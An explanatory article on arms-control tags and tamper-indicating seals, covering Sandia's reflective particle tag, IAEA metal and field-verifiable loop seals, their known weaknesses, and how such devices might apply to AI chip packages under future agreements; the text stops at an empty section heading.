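# Arms-control tags and seals, and their use on semiconductor packages

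## What tags and seals do, and what a chip package is

A tag is a feature that identifies one particular item, and a seal is a device that shows whether anyone has opened a closure since the seal went on. Inspectors use them to keep track of items they cannot watch continuously, such as treaty-limited missiles or casks of nuclear material. In the mid-1980s the United States Department of Energy directed its national laboratories to build high-security versions for arms control, as Jones recounts in *Improving Tag/Seal Technologies*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, also relies on seals. More recent proposals would apply tags and seals to computer chips, so that states could count the chips that train and run large AI models, or rely on a chip that reports how those chips are used.

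### A container left for a year

Suppose an inspector confirms that a steel container holds one missile part and nothing else, closes it, and leaves it for a year with the host, the party that holds the item. When she returns, she has to establish that this is the same container and that nobody has been inside it.

An inspector relies on a tag to identify a container. The simplest kind is a serial number or a bar code, according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Either works as a unique identifier as long as nobody wants to cheat, but a host can paint the same number on two containers. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) calculates how this weakness would affect inspections of tanks. In its example, a treaty allows 20,000 tanks spread over 50 sites, and the host secretly adds 10 percent more, giving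 each extra tank the number of a legal tank at another site. Inspectors who visit two sites a week and check one tank in ten would find a matching pair in only about 1.4 percent of weeks, so they would need a year to have an even chance of catching the fraud. With tags that nobody can reproduce, one visit to one site would expose the fraud with 98 percent probability, because a single tank without a valid tag would prove the violation.

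An applied tag is something the inspector adds, such as a patch of glittering particles in clear adhesive (the reflective particle tag). An intrinsic tag is a feature of the item itself, such as the fine roughness of a metal wall. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, rated intrinsic tags as the most secure because a random pattern running through a container's wall material is virtually impossible to move to another container. He added that building in such a pattern is often impractical when another party makes the item or the item already exists, both of which are common with AI chips.

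To find out whether anyone has been inside, the inspector threads a wire loop through the hasp and locks its ends in a small metal body. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) stresses that a seal, unlike a lock, does nothing to resist or delay entry. It only records that entry took place, and someone has to come back and inspect it. Johnston and Garcia, whose job at Los Alamos National Laboratory was to attack seals, also point out that a seal without its own identity is close to worthless, since the host could cut it off and fit an identical one. A security tag also has to show tampering, or the host could move it from one item to another.

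The wire loop is a passive seal, meaning it has no power supply. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that monitors the loop, often an optical fiber, and logs every opening and closing. According to Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, the IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals a year and some 2,000 active ones around 2006. Passive seals are cheap, but an inspector usually has to visit them and learns of a break only on arrival. Active seals can report a break promptly, but they cost more and their batteries need maintenance.

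A seal on the hasp gives no sign if the host drills through the side of the container, a gap that *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes. A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing whose walls show lasting evidence of any attempt to penetrate them. Anodized aluminum is a simple example, because a cut through its oxide layer exposes metal with a different texture. Other designs run optical fibers through the walls, so a drill that severs a fiber also stops the light. The IAEA's definition of a sealing system likewise includes the container, the means of attaching the seal and the seal itself, and inspectors must examine all three. If all three pass, the inspector has what is called continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that the item is the one she first examined and that nobody has altered it since.

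### Ways to cheat

Her confidence at the end of the year rests on a comparison. On the day she sealed the container she recorded the tag and the seal with an instrument, the reader, and kept the result as the reference reading. Now she takes a new reading and compares the two. (If she can check the seal where it hangs, without sending it to a laboratory, this is in-situ verification.)

Duplication means making a copy of a tag or seal that passes inspection. Tolk thought that an adversary might be willing to spend as much as several million dollars per tag in some systems, so a tag has to be more than tedious to copy. The usual defense is randomness. Don Bauder, who began the tagging work at Sandia National Laboratories, held that the hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by a random process. Even the maker doesn't know how to reproduce such a pattern. Electronics engineers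 use the term physical unclonable function, or PUF, for a physical object whose random manufacturing variation gives it a measurable fingerprint that is hard to reproduce. The fingerprint may be optical, like the scatter of particles in a resin, or electrical, like the pattern of ones and zeros that a chip's memory cells settle into when the power comes on. "Unclonable" means that forgers can't copy the object with present technology, a claim that has to be tested for each design.

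Transfer means moving a genuine tag or seal from its item to another without visible damage, and it defeats even a tag that can't be copied. Suppose the host has 100 tagged containers and one secret extra, and inspectors announce a visit to the site that holds the extra one. The host peels a tag off a container at another site and glues it to the extra one. The reader then finds a perfect match because the tag is genuine, but the match doesn't show that the tag is still on its original container.

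Fetter and Garwin asked that a tag show obvious signs of removal and that it sit on an essential part of the item, such as the turret of a tank, so that a limit on turrets is nearly a limit on tanks. The attachment is often the weak point. In *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson describes the toll stickers on windscreens in Switzerland and Austria. A sticker loses some of its ink when pulled off, which ought to prevent its use on a second car. Drivers got around this by brushing the sticky side along a dusty dashboard before putting the sticker on.

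Bypass means reaching the contents without touching the seal, for example by drilling through the container wall. Another route is through the underside, which is hard to inspect. The IAEA can put a seal between a spent-fuel container and an immovable object so inspectors don't have to lift the container to examine its bottom.

Even a flawless tag, seal and enclosure can't reveal that the contents were swapped before sealing. If a container held a dummy when it was sealed, an intact seal a year later shows only that the dummy is still inside. The IAEA sometimes seals material that has not yet been verified, to keep it in place, but the material must still be measured later. Anderson counts cases where the adversary applies the seal among the most difficult. His business example is a contractor who makes more of a product than the brand owner ordered. Close inspection of the surplus finds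 nothing wrong because it was made on the authorized line from authorized materials.

The host can also interfere with the comparison between a tag and its reference reading, without touching the container. He can alter the reference reading so that a false tag matches it, or alter the reader so that it reports a match for anything. Slides from a 2010 talk at ShmooCon, a computer-security conference, list tampering with the seal data and with the seal reader among more than 105 general methods of attack, along with planting insiders among the people who install or inspect seals. Laboratory tests can easily miss such tampering. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, which led the attacks on the Energy Department's fiber-optic tags and seals, never specifically assessed the readers, Jones writes, because it assumed that they would stay under the inspector's control. That assumption is reasonable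 for a camera that the inspector carries in her own luggage, but much weaker if she reads the tag from a distance. Fetter and Garwin warned that a host might then reroute the signals so that the reader gets its answer from a valid tag at another location.

### Scratches and tolerances

No two readings of the same tag agree exactly, because the reader sits at a slightly different angle each time and the tag picks up scratches and dirt between readings. The inspector therefore accepts a tag if the measured difference *d* between the new reading and the reference is no larger than some threshold *t*. A false rejection occurs when *d* is above *t* for a genuine tag, and a false acceptance occurs when *d* is at or below *t* for a copy.

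Johnston and Garcia describe the trade-off between accepting a copy and rejecting a genuine tag. Moving the threshold *t* to reduce one error usually increases the other. Wear makes the trade-off worse. If *t* is wide enough for a scratched genuine tag to pass, a copy can differ from the original by as much as the scratched tag does and still pass, which makes forgery easier. A tighter *t* rejects more genuine tags. With 10,000 tagged containers and a false-rejection rate of one in a thousand, each full round of inspections would produce about ten false accusations against the host.

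How much a false rejection matters depends on what happens after it. Johnston and Garcia consider false rejections about as undesirable as false acceptances in most applications, because a wrongful accusation of tampering can have serious repercussions. They make exceptions for items cheap enough to throw away on suspicion and for cases where a laboratory can reliably settle the matter afterwards. Fetter and Garwin also warned that a host might deliberately drive up the number of false alarms before starting to cheat, so that the real violation would look like another malfunction. Anderson reports a similar problem with the seals on truck speed limiters, which often break when a mechanic steam-cleans the engine. Drivers therefore know that a broken seal alone will not get them prosecuted.

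### Inside a chip package

A chip package is a container, at most a few centimeters wide, that holds the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. The package consists of the substrate, the connections, and the lid or molded body around the die.

A small chip usually has a molded body with no lid or seam. The manufacturer forms the body directly around the die from black epoxy resin containing fine silica particles. A large processor more often has a metal lid, glued to the substrate around its rim, with a heat-conducting layer between the lid and the silicon. Some large processors have no lid, and the cooler presses on the bare back of the die.

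The substrate is a miniature circuit board with many layers. It spreads the very fine connections of the die out to a spacing that an ordinary board can handle. On its underside, in most designs, an array of solder balls joins the package to the board. On its upper side much smaller solder bumps join it to the die, which lies face down, with its transistors toward the substrate. (In cheaper packages fine wires do the work of the bumps, and the die lies face up.)

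In an AI accelerator, the type of chip that does the bulk arithmetic for AI models, stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor die. Each stack consists of thin memory dies with vertical connections running through them. An interposer, a layer of extremely fine wiring that links the memory to the processor, often lies between the silicon and the substrate. A package that a treaty would count as one chip may therefore contain dozens of separate pieces of silicon.

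The comparison with the steel container is fairly good. A lid is a wall closed with a line of glue, while a molded body has no closure. The solder side faces the board, so an inspector can see little of it, as with the bottom of a fuel container. A host with ordinary repair equipment can melt the solder and lift off the whole package, and with more care he can pry off a lid. A tag on the lid stays with the lid when it is removed. Fetter and Garwin's rule is to put the tag on the essential part, which in a package is the die, but the lid or resin covers the die.

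### Two kinds of chip

Proposals for AI agreements involve two very different kinds of chip. The first, the accelerator, is large, draws hundreds of watts, and needs a cooler against its top face. It is the treaty-limited item, as the tank is in conventional arms control, and an inspector mainly wants to know that the accelerator in front of her is one the host declared.

A verification chip measures or attests to compliance with an agreement, and states that distrust each other must both be able to trust it. It can be small and draw little power, which leaves the top of its package free. But the inspector requires more of it because she relies on what it reports. The IAEA holds that if someone has compromised a security-critical component of one of its instruments, the agency cannot authenticate the instrument's information or use it to draw conclusions. The same would apply to a verification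 chip with an altered die, even if its package were genuine.

The host also worries that a foreign verification chip inside its data center might be used for spying. For tags, Fetter and Garwin suggested that the inspecting side supply twice as many as needed and let the host pick half at random to take apart. That would be too expensive for accelerators. It could work for a cheap verification chip, although a hidden circuit among millions of transistors is much harder to find than a hidden camera.

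With either chip, the inspector examines a closed package with a mark on it. By itself, the mark identifies at best the piece of metal or resin that carries it. To identify the silicon die inside, she also needs evidence that the metal or resin has stayed with the same die all along, and someone she trusts must have known what that die was before the package was closed.

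## The reflective particle tag

The reflective particle tag is a patch of clear resin full of flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore. An inspector paints it onto an item and hardens it. Under a lamp, some flakes reflect light into the camera while the rest stay dark, and this pattern serves as the item's fingerprint. Sandia National Laboratories developed the tag for missiles, and its engineers have published much of the detail, including the recipe for the resin.

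### A tag for rocket motors

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1982. The treaty would reduce long-range missiles without abolishing them, so an inspector who found a missile would need a way to tell whether it was permitted. Fuller, a former manager of the Department of Energy's tagging work, says in the slides *US START TID Development Program* (2006) that the department contracted Sandia in the mid-1980s to develop a tag for the first-stage rocket motors. Fetter and Garwin describe a "glint" tag from Sandia in which glitter paint covered a serial number.

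In 1988 or 1989 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated the first version, "on the sly" in Fuller's phrase, on behalf of the Pentagon's Joint Staff. He thinks the embarrassment probably helped bring in money. The department formed a group of seven laboratories in which one would develop a tag and another would attack it. The engineers assumed that the host had an unlimited budget and unsupervised access to the tag between inspections. They also ruled out hidden features, so that security could not depend on the host's ignorance of the design. An improved reflective particle tag passed after Livermore attacked it again. A rival method that used ultrasound to read the internal structure of a missile casing also passed. The effort cost about $30 million over six years.

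In 1989 the US government was demonstrating Sandia's tag to the Soviet delegation, although nobody could yet produce it for field use. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which led the Pentagon's work on verification technology, hired the contractor BDM to turn laboratory prototypes into field equipment. Hill, Dreasei and McCann (1994) report in *Tagging RDT&E*, BDM's account of that contract, that the work on this tag took about 33,000 hours and $1.7 million.

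Inspectors never used the tag under START. On April 18, 1991, the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered BDM to stop developing it. The treaty, signed that July, gave inspectors the right to read identifiers that the host supplied and applied. The Defense Nuclear Agency archived ten sets of equipment. Fuller recalls that the system had been made ready for deployment and that training was under way, whereas Hill and colleagues estimated that another six months of work remained.

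The cancellation is poor evidence against the tag. Fuller thinks it plausible that one or both governments found the method too complicated or too intrusive, but equally plausible that the reason was American political convenience. Sandia's later papers describe a tag developed for treaty items but report no use under any treaty. In their 2016 talk *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, about a sealed motion detector that would accompany a treaty item, Glaser, DeLand and colleagues still used the reflective particle tag as their example of a tag that is very hard to duplicate.

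### Bauder's four principles

Don Bauder's point about random patterns was one of four principles about copying, which Tolk reported in 1992.

Bauder held that anyone with identical technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design. Tolk cited a run of counterfeit credit-card holograms from Hong Kong as evidence. A forger without the right machine may be unable to copy such a pattern for years, but this offers little protection between two states with comparable industries. The hematite tag avoids the problem because it has no specified design, and anyone who follows the recipe again gets a different tag.

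Tolk also held that any surface feature can be duplicated. He conceded that there is a limit to the detail a forger can copy, but wrote that demonstrations, which he did not describe, had shown the principle to hold at every magnification practical for field use. Two years earlier, Fetter and Garwin had listed the detailed roughness of a metal surface among patterns that nobody could reproduce. They also suggested that inspectors take rubber castings of engraved serial numbers as a record, but a casting good enough for that purpose could also help a forger make a mold. The disagreement is about scale. A stronger microscope may expose a copy, but the inspector then has to find exactly the same spot again, and slight corrosion does more harm. Tolk's principle looks more like an engineer's judgment about the instruments of 1992 than a general law.

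The claim that any two-dimensional pattern can be duplicated, however complicated, is better supported. A camera records a finite grid of pixels. The reader BDM tested produced images of 484 by 512 pixels in 256 shades of gray, so a printer with finer resolution can reproduce everything the camera can distinguish. Adding detail too fine for the camera to record does not protect a flat pattern against copying.

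Bauder's last principle, which favors random patterns in several dimensions, ranks tags by difficulty but doesn't establish that any of them is safe. Tolk added that nobody had demonstrated a practical process for copying a "properly designed" tag of this kind. The qualifier matters because Livermore had defeated the first version only a few years before, even though it had a random three-dimensional pattern. The government classified many of the defeat methods, so an outsider can't tell whether Livermore copied the tag, moved it or fooled the tag reader.

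### Making the tag

In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues give the tag's historical recipe as 72 percent hematite, a mineral, and 28 percent resin by weight. The resin is an equal blend of two commercial products that harden under ultraviolet light. Tolk explains that Sandia chose crushed hematite mainly for its irregularly shaped particles, which add detail that the reader can check and a forger must reproduce. Flakes of aluminized plastic film would be enough against weaker adversaries.

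The operator marks out an area on the item, daubs the wet mixture onto it and cures it with a portable lamp. In the 1990 version, the operator then added a clear protective coat and cured the patch again. The resin has to be thick enough to hold the flakes up while it is wet and stable enough afterwards to keep them from turning, because a flake that turns by a degree or two may no longer show up in the picture. Ultraviolet light cures the layer only partly, because the flakes shade the resin beneath them. Merkle and colleagues tried a two-part epoxy that comes with the hematite already in it and sets in about five minutes. They cautioned that the older resin had gone through extensive security evaluation and that a replacement would need the same.

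Published particle sizes differ. Merkle and colleagues bought new ore from the original deposit, had it ground to match the historical supply, and measured a mean diameter of 177 micrometers, with a standard deviation of 88. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) gives about 80 micrometers, and *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by the same team, gives 80 to 100. None of these sources explains the difference. Because volume is proportional to the cube of diameter, a tag with 80-micrometer particles would contain about eleven times as many as a tag with the same weight of 177-micrometer particles, so a security estimate made for one size does not apply to the other.

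### Reading the tag

Each flat facet of hematite acts as a small mirror. It reflects light from a lamp into the camera only if it faces halfway between the two, to within about one degree in the reader that docks onto the tag. Most flakes therefore stay dark under any one lamp. When the reader switches to a lamp at another angle, the bright flakes go dark and others light up.

BDM's reader had 20 lamps and took one image with each. Hill and colleagues set out what happened next:

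1. The operator lined up the reader with marks on the tag. Tolk says it had to sit within about one millimeter of its earlier position, because beyond that the reflections change significantly.
2. Software shifted and rotated each new image until white squares printed on the tag fell where the computer expected them, which brought the new image and the reference to within about one pixel of each other.
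3. It discarded everything except the brightest 1 percent of pixels, so that the background played no part in the comparison.
4. It nudged the new image by one pixel in each of eight directions, and rotated it slightly both ways, and kept the best match.

The match is a correlation number. If *a* is the brightness of a pixel in the new image and *b* the brightness of the same pixel in the reference, then

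correlation number = 100 × Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²),

where the sums run over the bright pixels in the area that the two images share. Identical images score 100, and images with no bright pixel in common score 0. Suppose each image has 2,000 equally bright pixels and 1,000 of them coincide. The score is then 50. Because the formula divides by the overall brightness of both images, a weaker lamp does not lower the score.

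The software produced 20 such numbers, one for each lamp, and used their median to decide whether the tag was genuine. Tolk reports that Sandia's own software subtracted one image from the other and measured how much light was left over. If both images contain the same total energy *E*, and *c* is the correlation number, the energy left after subtraction is 2*E*(1 − *c*/100), so a pair of images that scores well on one measure also scores well on the other.

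An inspector can also match tags by eye, without a computer. Sandia built a reader around an instant-print camera, whose prints looked like photographs of a starry sky. Experienced operators matched the prints very reliably by picking out "constellations," which is good enough to tell two genuine tags apart. However, they could not reliably notice when a constellation had moved slightly, so they could miss a careful counterfeit.

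### Photographs, holograms and peeling

If a forger photographs the tag under one lamp and prints a flawless copy, the copy will match the genuine tag under that lamp. Under another lamp, a different set of flakes lights up on the genuine tag, but the printed spots stay where they are. Merkle and colleagues found that images of one tag under different lamps differ as much as images of different tags under the same lamp. Smartt and colleagues measured something similar in 2014. Two frames of a tag under the same lamp shared 25 to 28 percent of their features, and frames under different lamps shared less than 1 percent. A photograph could therefore match the genuine tag under one of BDM's twenty lamps but would fail under the other nineteen.

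Copying the angles of the flakes is harder than copying their positions, because reflection doubles any error in angle. If a facet is tilted two degrees off, the light it reflects is four degrees off, which is enough to miss the camera in the docking reader.

A forger might instead try a hologram, or a molded sheet of tiny mirrors that shows a separate pattern for each lamp. Comparing images alone could not rule this out, so Tolk also had the inspector look at the tag through a small microscope to check that the reflectors have the right size and shape, appear to be the right material, and produce the flashes. The forger then has to use hematite, or something that passes for it at that magnification. Tolk also thought that letting inspectors take home a few randomly chosen tags for analysis would deter most adversaries. Such sampling suits a cheap seal better than a tag bonded to an expensive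 item.

The resin is meant to prevent an adversary from moving a genuine tag. It holds the flakes in position and bonds the tag directly to the item, with no backing, so the tag should break into small pieces if someone tries to peel it off. BDM pulled tags straight off their surfaces and found that they tended to break apart well before they came loose. Hill and colleagues limited their conclusion to this kind of separation. The pull tests did not cover using a solvent or removing a thin layer of the item along with the tag. Fetter and Garwin suggested that part of a glued tag could change color or melt on contact with the glue's solvent. Cutting out the surface of a rocket motor would ruin it, and Fuller's group accepted only systems that nobody could remove without damaging the item.

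Accidental damage makes inspection harder because an inspector has to tell scratches and dents from marks left by a blade. In 2010, Merkle and colleagues were still developing software to help with this.

### The trials

BDM tested the system in Albuquerque in the first week of November 1990. Operators built tags on samples of missile material and read them on a workbench, then read tags on mock-ups in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and cold. Hill and colleagues report a high rate of false rejections, especially in extreme cold, where the batteries drained before the equipment had warmed up. Strong sunlight degraded the images. Tags also scored lower when operators used a different set of equipment from the one used for the reference reading, which is a problem for an inspectorate with several sets. In separate environmental tests, salt fog and fungus lowered the correlation for tags on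 aluminum and steel by more than 15 points because the metal around them corroded. Tags on composites were not significantly affected.

After changing the equipment and software, BDM took further readings in September and October 1991 and used them to choose a threshold. If the inspector accepts any tag with a median score of at least 20.6, the predicted chance of rejecting a genuine tag is one in a million, and the predicted chance of accepting a different tag is about 3.5 × 10⁻²². With a threshold of 41.2, the predicted chance of accepting a different tag falls to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but the chance of rejecting a genuine one rises to one in a thousand. Probabilities this small can only come from extending a curve far beyond the readings.

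They also concern unlike tags, meaning other random tags that nobody had tried to match to the reference. For a deliberate copy, the figure of 10⁻²² is irrelevant and the threshold is more informative. In the simplified case of equally bright pixels, a copy scores 20.6 if about a fifth of its bright pixels coincide with those of the original. Because the software takes the median, the copy needs that score under only about half of the lamps. Such a copy would pass the image comparison, though examination under the microscope may still reveal it.

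Sandia's 2010 prototype automated the lights, the camera and the database. Merkle and colleagues ran 1,543 trials on three tags, removing the reader between readings. The system ran correctly in 86 percent of the trials, and it validated the tag in every one of those. The other 14 percent failed because of software. Reading the printed label caused 73 percent of these failures, capturing the image caused 25 percent, and handling data caused 2 percent. The optical fingerprint was more dependable than the serial number next to it, and Merkle and colleagues proposed a better barcode.

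About 1,327 readings without a rejection would put the false-rejection rate below roughly 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the readings were independent. They were not fully independent, because they came from only three tags. The trial was far too small to check BDM's target of one in a million. The prototype used only two lamp angles, for simplicity, and Merkle and colleagues wrote that a field version would use more to make copying harder.

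### A reader that does not touch the tag

The docking reader has to clamp onto a flat frame around the tag, but some hosts will not allow contact with the item, and some items are curved. A handheld camera would avoid these problems, but it moves with the inspector's hand. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues explain why this movement affects security as well as convenience. Even a minimal movement in the docking reader produces a completely different pattern, and the same sensitivity exposes a forgery whose flakes are set at slightly wrong angles. Optics that tolerate hand movement will also tolerate those wrong angles. The team hoped to make up for the lost security by recording the shape of each particle and perhaps its color. To add color, they made glass particles with coatings that reflect red, green and blue light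 in differing proportions, but had not yet tested them.

The 2014 version of the reader works about 10 centimeters above the tag. The inspector watches a screen and moves the reader until two crosshairs overlap and a marker like the bubble in a spirit level sits in the center. The camera then takes about 100 frames at 90 frames per second while three lamps flash in turn. The system also varies the focus during the burst so that every part of an uneven tag is sharp in some frame (Smartt 2014, *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags*). Software keeps the four best frames for each lamp and looks for small distinctive features that appear in both the new image and the reference.

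Smartt and colleagues tested feature matching on two tags. Between 7.9 and 35.6 percent of the features matched when they read the same tag twice, and almost none matched when they compared the two tags. They set the threshold for acceptance at 5 percent and called the choice arbitrary. The separation is clear on average, but under one lamp, three of the four images of one genuine tag scored below 10 percent, not far above the threshold. Two tags are too few to show how often a worn or dirty tag would score below 5 percent.

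The test was meant to show that the reader would reject a counterfeit, but it used the other genuine tag as the counterfeit. So neither this test nor the 2010 trials included a skilled copy. Livermore's attack on the improved tag presumably did, but Fuller's slides give only the outcome.

### How many patterns there are

This illustrative calculation, which is not a Sandia result, shows why two tags will not match by accident. The docking reader locates the center of a particle to about ±6.7 micrometers, so the tag can be treated as a grid of cells 13.4 micrometers wide. A field 15 millimeters across then has about 1,119 cells on each side, or 1.25 million in all. Specifying one particle's cell takes about 20.26 bits, so listing the cells of 1,000 particles in a numbered order takes about 20,260 bits. About 8,530 of those bits encode the order, and subtracting them because the particles are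 not numbered leaves about 11,700. Particle positions therefore allow something like 2 to the power of 11,700 distinguishable tags, before counting tilt and shape.

An inspector accepts partial matches. If someone lays a second, unrelated tag of 1,000 particles over the first, on average about 0.8 of its particles will fall by chance into occupied cells (1,000 × 1,000 / 1.25 million). The probability that 100 of them do is around 1 in 10¹⁶⁸. Particles that clump together in the wet resin would make a chance match more likely, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters.

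The bit count does not measure what a forgery would cost, because a forger would copy the genuine tag rather than make tags at random until one matched. The 11,700 bits amount to less than 1.5 kilobytes of data. To reproduce the tag, he would need a way to find particles of the right shape and set each one in the resin at the right place and tilt, without disturbing its neighbors. A machine that placed one particle per second would finish 1,000 in about 17 minutes, while a technician who placed one per hour would need six weeks, making the copy far more expensive. Even the slower method might not deter an adversary with the budget that Tolk had in mind.

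Smartt and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared their two readers. They say that no formalism gives an absolute value for security, because security depends partly on how hard the tag is to replicate. They settled for a figure of merit that rises with the number of particles in view and the detail in each particle's outline, and falls as the tolerances for tilt and position widen. The handheld reader sees about 12 times as many particles as the docking reader, but its tilt tolerance is about 3.5 times wider, and these two effects cancel. The handheld reader also resolves 25 points along a particle's outline, compared with 16 for the docking reader, and locates centers to ±3.4 micrometers, compared with ±6.7. Multiplying those two improvements (about 1.6 and 2) gives the published result, a figure of merit three times higher for the handheld reader.

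They describe this comparison as very rough, and it supports only the conclusion that the new reader is not obviously worse at telling tags apart. The figure grows in proportion to the number of particles, whereas the number of possible patterns grows exponentially, so it does not measure information in the sense of the example above. It also does not measure the forger's effort. In the figure, more particles offset looser angles, and that trade helps a forger who can place particles well but can't control their tilt.

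### Who holds the reference images

The parties also have to agree on who keeps the reference reading. Fetter and Garwin thought the pattern could be public, since nobody is supposed to be able to reproduce such a tag. Tolk was more cautious and wrote that a much more secure kind of tag is needed if an adversary has either the tagged item or the data needed to copy the tag for a long time. Under a treaty, these views have nearly the same practical implications, because the host has the tag for years and can photograph it under as many lamps as he likes, with a better camera than the inspector's. Keeping the inspector's images from the host therefore gains very little, though it might hinder a third party who has never been near the item.

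A host who can alter the reference images does not need to forge the tag, so protecting the images from change matters much more than keeping them secret. Both sides could digitally sign the image file on the day the tag goes on and each keep a copy, so that comparing the copies would reveal any later change.

The files are small enough for an inspector to carry. BDM's 20 images took up nearly 5 megabytes, but keeping only the brightest pixels cut storage by more than 90 percent, so a set fitted on a floppy disk. The handheld reader of 2014 stored its reference features on its own computer, so whoever controlled the computer between visits could tamper with them.

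Some hosts would want more control than this. Smartt and colleagues mention cases in which the host applies the tag and reads it himself while the inspector only watches. The new reading then comes from an instrument the host operates. He might also have prepared two matching tags beforehand, which is easier than copying a given one because he can choose a pattern he knows how to make twice. He can't do this if the inspector mixes and applies the tag herself. Fuller writes that the START engineers believed this approach was more secure but did not assume the inspector would be allowed to use it.

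The advice about openness changes if the tag contains something hidden. Fetter and Garwin liked the idea of subtle features that only a laboratory could check, such as an altered isotopic composition in one part of the tag. Merkle and colleagues reported investigating "unobvious security signatures" for the resin. The inspector would have to keep the record of such a feature secret, and the host would have to accept a foreign material on his equipment without knowing everything in it.

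## Metal and fiber-optic loop seals in IAEA safeguards

The IAEA has routinely used loop seals since the 1960s, whereas the reflective particle tag never reached treaty inspectors. A loop seal holds both ends of a wire or optical fiber in a small body. A chip package has nowhere to thread such a loop, although the server or cabinet around it may. To open a hasp sealed this way, a host has to cut the loop, pull an end out of the body, or open the body. The designs differ mostly in how soon the inspector learns of this and how much equipment she has to trust to detect it.

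### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's metal cap seal was adapted from a United States Internal Revenue Service seal and entered service in 1966, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). It is about the size of a coin and can be used only once. The inspector threads a multistranded wire through the closure, brings the ends together inside a metal base, and snaps a double copper cap over them.

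Every seal has a number and, on its inner surfaces, marks that are harder to copy. Before a seal leaves the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, staff scratch these surfaces, add solder and photograph the result. Heidi Smartt, who leads Sandia's work on new loop seals, described the procedure to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The scratches follow no design, so they have the randomness that Bauder wanted, but they are much flatter than a layer of hematite flakes.

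The marks are inside the cap seal, so it makes sense to keep photographs of them secret, unlike photographs of a reflective particle tag. The host can't see the marks without opening the seal, unless he can image through the metal. A stolen photograph would therefore give a forger information he couldn't easily get from the seal itself.

When the inspector returns, she looks over the container and the wire, cuts the wire, and fits a new seal. She takes the old one back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photographs. They also look for other signs of tampering by handling the seal and studying its surface, which Smartt called relatively subjective. The wire is a separate weakness, since the host might cut it and join it again without touching the body. In 2013 Sandia's slides listed an eddy-current instrument for finding such splices as still under investigation.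 (It induces small currents in the metal, which a cut or a joint disturbs.)

Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, put the number of metal seals at about 16,000 a year. In 2021 the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals, out of a total of 27,900 seals of all kinds. The materials for a metal seal cost perhaps a dollar, but examining the returned seals takes about two staff members. If two people split 17,000 seals evenly, each would have roughly 12 minutes per seal.

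The delay is a more serious problem than the labor. Suppose the host opens a container the day after the inspector leaves and closes it with a forged seal. The inspector returns a year later, finds an unbroken wire and a plausible cap, and takes the seal to Vienna, where someone opens it and sees the wrong scratches more than a year after the violation. She had to put a new seal on the container before anyone had examined the old one, so inspectors would have to go back and measure the contents again.

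### A passive seal that inspectors can check on site

The IAEA spent years looking for a replacement for the old seal. In a public call for ideas, it asked whether an inspector could authenticate a seal in the field without breaking it, and whether new materials could make tampering more obvious. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), writing from inside the agency, said that the old seal had become part of the culture of safeguards and that its successor had to balance security against cost and ease of use. In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White, Parada and colleagues (2024) gave the old seal's age as another reason to replace it. It had been in the field for more than 45 years, and the longer a design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness he has found.

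In June 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for the new seal. Inspectors had to be able to verify it in place with few or no tools. The seal needed an identity that nobody could reproduce, and its body had to show tampering. It had to survive a drop of 1.2 meters and a person stepping on it. The IAEA also wanted it to last up to three years at temperatures between −50 and +150 °C. The wire had to stay in the body under a constant load of at least 30 kilograms. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) quotes this last requirement because it ruled out one of the team's own designs.

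The IAEA demonstrated the field verifiable passive seal in 2022. It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, has no battery or electronics, and is attached by the inspector without tools. The mechanism that grips the wire must therefore be part of the seal, but the IAEA's announcement does not describe it. Unique structures and patterns etched into the surfaces of the components identify each seal.

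To install the seal, the inspector enters its location into a handheld reader and takes three reference photographs with a special lens and light. On her next visit, she photographs the seal again with the same kind of reader and compares the images. She learns the result at the container, so she can ask for the contents to be measured the same day. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, where, and when, which the IAEA used to track by hand.

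An on-site check is more limited than a laboratory examination. In Vienna, staff can take a metal seal apart, use any instrument they like and examine surfaces that the host has never seen. In the field, the inspector depends on three photographs and on the host not having altered the reader, but she gets a prompt answer without destroying the seal. White and colleagues still recommend replacing individual seals from time to time, because a seal left in place for years gives the host time to plan an attack on it.

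How easily a seal can be copied depends on how the IAEA produces the etched pattern. If a machine cuts the pattern from a stored file, then by Bauder's principle anyone with the file and a similar machine can make a duplicate, unless the etching leaves random variation that the seal reader can detect. The IAEA claims that nobody can replicate or replace the components without detection, but its announcement includes no test results.

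The replacement has been slow. In 2022 the IAEA had made only a few of the new seals for early use and planned to expand from 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (August 2025) still described the new seal as gradually replacing the metal one, without giving numbers. Both types were therefore still in service nearly three years after the announcement.

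### Sandia's loop seals

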